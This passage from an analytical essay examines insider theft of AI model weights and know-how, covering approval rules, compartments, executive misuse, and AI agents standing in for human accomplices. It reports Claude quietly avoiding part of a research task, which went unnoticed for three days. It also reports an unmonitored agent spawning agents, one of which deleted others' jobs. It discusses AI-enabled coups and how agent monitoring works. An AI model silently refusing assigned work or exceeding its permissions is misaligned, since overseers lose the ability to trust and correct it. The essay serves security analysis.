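or one every 5,000 years. But the first thief might persuade someone. If he asks one colleague and has a 10% chance of success, the expected number is 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002 a year, or one every 500 years. That is ten times the figure for pairs who reach the same decision by chance.

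On these assumptions, a rule that really requires two willing thieves makes theft much rarer, and nearly all the remaining thefts involve recruitment. This supports the second premise better than anything in CERT's cases.

This holds only if the approver knows about the theft. A colleague who approves a request because he believes it is honest is not an accomplice, and the person who made it is still a lone thief.

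The rule's effect therefore depends on how carefully people approve requests. Anthropic says its employees, who review some of the commands that its coding tool wants to run, have become less cautious because they hardly ever find anything malicious. Approvers may take more care when they know that a request concerns the weights. The request also leaves a record of who asked and who agreed, which should strengthen a thief's fear of being caught (CERT's loop B1) before he has taken anything.

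CERT has little evidence that thieves recruit when they lack access, since most of the leader cases that Moore and colleagues studied had no second insider. The restrictions in those cases also differed from those on model weights. Daniel needed Anna for contracts that he couldn't open, but two engineers who can both request the weights can get the same material, so the second contributes only a signature.

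The employees who matter most here run the computers that hold the weights, and they do much the same work as system administrators. None of CERT's IP thieves was a system administrator, so its cases don't show whether one who wanted to steal something would recruit a colleague.

### Who could use stolen weights

The third premise is true of a thief who wants to compete with the developer. Serving a frontier model to millions of customers takes many computers and the engineers to run them. A large company or a government could also study the weights to learn how the developer built the model.

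Running a single copy is much cheaper. A two-terabyte model would need at least 15 AI chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each, or about two eight-chip servers. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour, the two servers would cost about $420,000 a year. That is a lot for one engineer, but a small company could pay it, and it is a tiny fraction of what training the model cost.

Other uses don't require computers to run the model. A thief could post the weights online, as happened with Mistral's and Meta's models, or sell them, though the thieves in CERT's cases rarely sold what they took. The buyer might be a large organization, but if it learned of the theft only afterwards, it benefited from the theft without leading it.

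So the third premise may be right about who would gain most from stolen weights, but that doesn't show who would steal them. The premise applies better to know-how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen training recipe is little use to someone without the computers, data and engineers to carry it out, although he might pass it on to somebody who has them. A lone thief needs an employer or a great deal of money to use a recipe, but he can do something with weights on his first day.

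A rival may not need a thief or a leader inside the company, because it can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means putting many questions to the model and training its own model on the answers. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August report counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and the copying model measurably improves at certain high-risk tasks. Anthropic also expects stealing the weights to become more attractive as it makes distillation harder.

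Someone can also steal the use of a model without taking its weights. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic gained unauthorized access to several of its models, including Mythos Preview, which the company had held back from general release. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks but didn't obtain any weights.

### Know-how that leaves with one person

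The opposite argument is that theft of know-how would follow the Entitled Independent pattern. Researchers helped create the methods they use, rivals want to hire them, and one person can take much of what he knows with him. He doesn't need a leader, because his new employer supplies the computers and colleagues.

RAND's work gives this some support. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that a single knowledgeable employee can be enough for a theft of know-how. They also list former employees as a separate risk, which the 2024 report on weights did not. The experts they consulted thought even the least capable attackers could exploit that risk. These experts were more worried about people, including employees who accidentally reveal something in conversation, than about any technical weakness.

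These are opinions about what could happen, and no one counted actual thefts. The researchers consulted 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten who answered separately, and combined their yes-or-no ratings into five-point scores. The only example they give of the risk from former employees appears to be Ding's case, which doesn't illustrate the risk from remembered knowledge well because he copied documents.

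The entitlement part of the argument is plausible but may often be irrelevant. Martin knew the scheduler was company software, whatever he felt about it, but a researcher who explains a training trick over dinner may never have thought of it as belonging to anyone. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that AI research has a culture of open discussion, and that researchers may not know which details they may publish and which they must protect. This researcher feels neither ownership nor a grievance. Since he doesn't mean to misuse his access, CERT wouldn't call him a malicious insider.

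Hiring creates a similar difficulty, because an engineer who joins a competitor uses some of what he learned at his old company, and much of this is lawful. Only some of the know-how that moves between AI companies is stolen, so the argument explains how know-how spreads better than it explains theft. Some of this know-how would have spread anyway. Other developers may discover a technique for themselves, which can make it lose its value within weeks, and rivals can sometimes guess a technique from how a finished model behaves.

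One person can remember an idea that fits into a few sentences, but he can't memorize a pipeline of tens of thousands of lines. To take the pipeline, he has to copy files, as Ding did, or rebuild it with other people who worked on it. A departure review might find traces of copied files, but his logs won't show what he remembers.

A developer can limit what any one person knows by dividing its research into compartments, groups that may not see each other's work. RAND's report describes how this becomes stricter at each of its security levels for know-how:

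- At level 2, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it.
- At level 3, the company defines formal compartments and controls who may enter each one.
- At level 4, encryption separates the compartments, so even an employee planted by a foreign government should reach only one area of research.
- At level 5, nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

The higher levels divide work into compartments, which prevents researchers from combining ideas from different areas, often how they make progress. Level 4 also restricts employees' foreign travel and social media, and level 5 may require them to live on site. The experts largely agreed about the drawbacks and about the threat, but disagreed about whether the protection was worth it.

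Compartments would also change which CERT pattern a theft resembles, because they divide know-how the way Daniel's employer divided the code, the contracts and the support notes. A lone thief could still take a single idea, but a thief who wanted a complete training recipe would need people from several compartments, each with a different piece. CERT expects leaders to recruit in that situation. The leader might well be an outside company that can hire from every compartment. CERT's explanation of recruitment therefore fits carefully divided know-how better than it fits weights, where a second person has no separate piece to bring.

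### The executive who need not steal

Both arguments assume that the thief has to get something out of the company. A chief executive or another senior manager who already decides what the most capable model works on doesn't need to copy it. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic reported in August 2026 that an internal model, "Model 2", appeared more powerful than Mythos, its top model at the time, and that it didn't plan to release Model 2. Nothing suggests that anyone at Anthropic has misused it. But when a company keeps its strongest model for internal use, outsiders would have to steal the model to get the advantage that the people directing its use already have.

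Suppose such an executive uses the model for a private purpose, such as planning his own business or gaining influence over officials. The weights stay on the company's servers and no unusual amount of data leaves, so limits on how fast data can leave don't help. There may also be no resignation to trigger a review. If his use of the model harmed the company's systems or information, CERT might regard him as a malicious insider who misused his access, but he wouldn't fit its definition of an IP thief.

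He resembles an Ambitious Leader in some ways, since he has a larger purpose and other people carry out his plan, but he can give them instructions. Daniel had to tell Anna enough to win her over, and she could refuse. Employees who get an assignment from their chief executive may have no reason to think anything is wrong. An approval rule also protects less if the approver works for the person making the request.

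An executive still depends on people who could object, including the engineers who run the model and the board members. Whether they can act depends on what they know and whom they can tell. In March 2026, Anthropic expanded the channels for employees to report breaches of its safety policy and added a way to ask informally about possible breaches. In April it authorized its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, to request outside review of its risk reports. RAND's report also includes whistleblower protection from level 2 upward. These measures address misuse by an executive more directly than limits on copying do, but they can't help if nobody recognizes the misuse.

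### AI agents in place of colleagues

A leader's need for other people gives some protection against theft, because any of them might refuse or report him. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, could weaken that protection. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes this argument about political power. People who seized power in the past needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, but a leader with loyal AI systems that could do that work would need far fewer of them. The same reasoning can also apply to theft.

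If Daniel used agents to write his business plan, sort the hospitals' contracts and adapt the scheduler for sale, he would no longer need three colleagues to keep quiet. CERT's loop B2, the risk that someone notices the planning, would be weaker because coworkers would have fewer conversations to overhear.

The earlier 33% chance that none of five recruits would report Daniel assumes that the five decide independently. Five copies of the same model, given the same request, will probably respond alike. If there is a 20% chance that the model objects, the chance that none of the five copies objects is closer to 80% than to 33%. This similarity can also protect a company, because if the developer has trained the model to refuse such requests reliably, none of the copies will help Daniel. With human recruits, he could have moved on to someone more willing.

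Anna could refuse Daniel and then report him to her manager. If a model quietly declines, it stops its own part of the work, but the company may not learn that anybody asked. According to thezvi, Anthropic found that Claude had avoided part of a research task that involved inventing new ways to make models behave badly. Nobody noticed for three days, until someone read through the work by hand.

Agents can do much of the work of a new business's staff, but they cannot replace a recruit who has access the leader lacks. An agent with only Daniel's permissions can open only what Daniel can open, so he would still need Anna for the contracts. This holds only if companies keep each agent's permissions as narrow as those of the person it works for. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that internal AI tools with broad access may reveal restricted material to the wrong employees.

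A company can also record everything an agent does, but it can't record everything colleagues say to each other. So a leader who relies on agents might be easier to catch than one who relies on friends, if someone examines the records. Anthropic uses AI systems to check samples of its agents' work, and by August 2026 these systems were passing about 50 sessions a week to human reviewers. That is a small number for a company whose employees use agents constantly, though the automated checks cover far more.

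The August report describes an incident for which Anthropic had no such records. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on computers with very sensitive resources, and Anthropic wasn't monitoring that employee's use of AI. The agent started other agents, also unmonitored, and one of them deleted many jobs belonging to other people. Anthropic learned about the agents from the deletion. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this without records. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the incident, although its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of its most sensitive computers.
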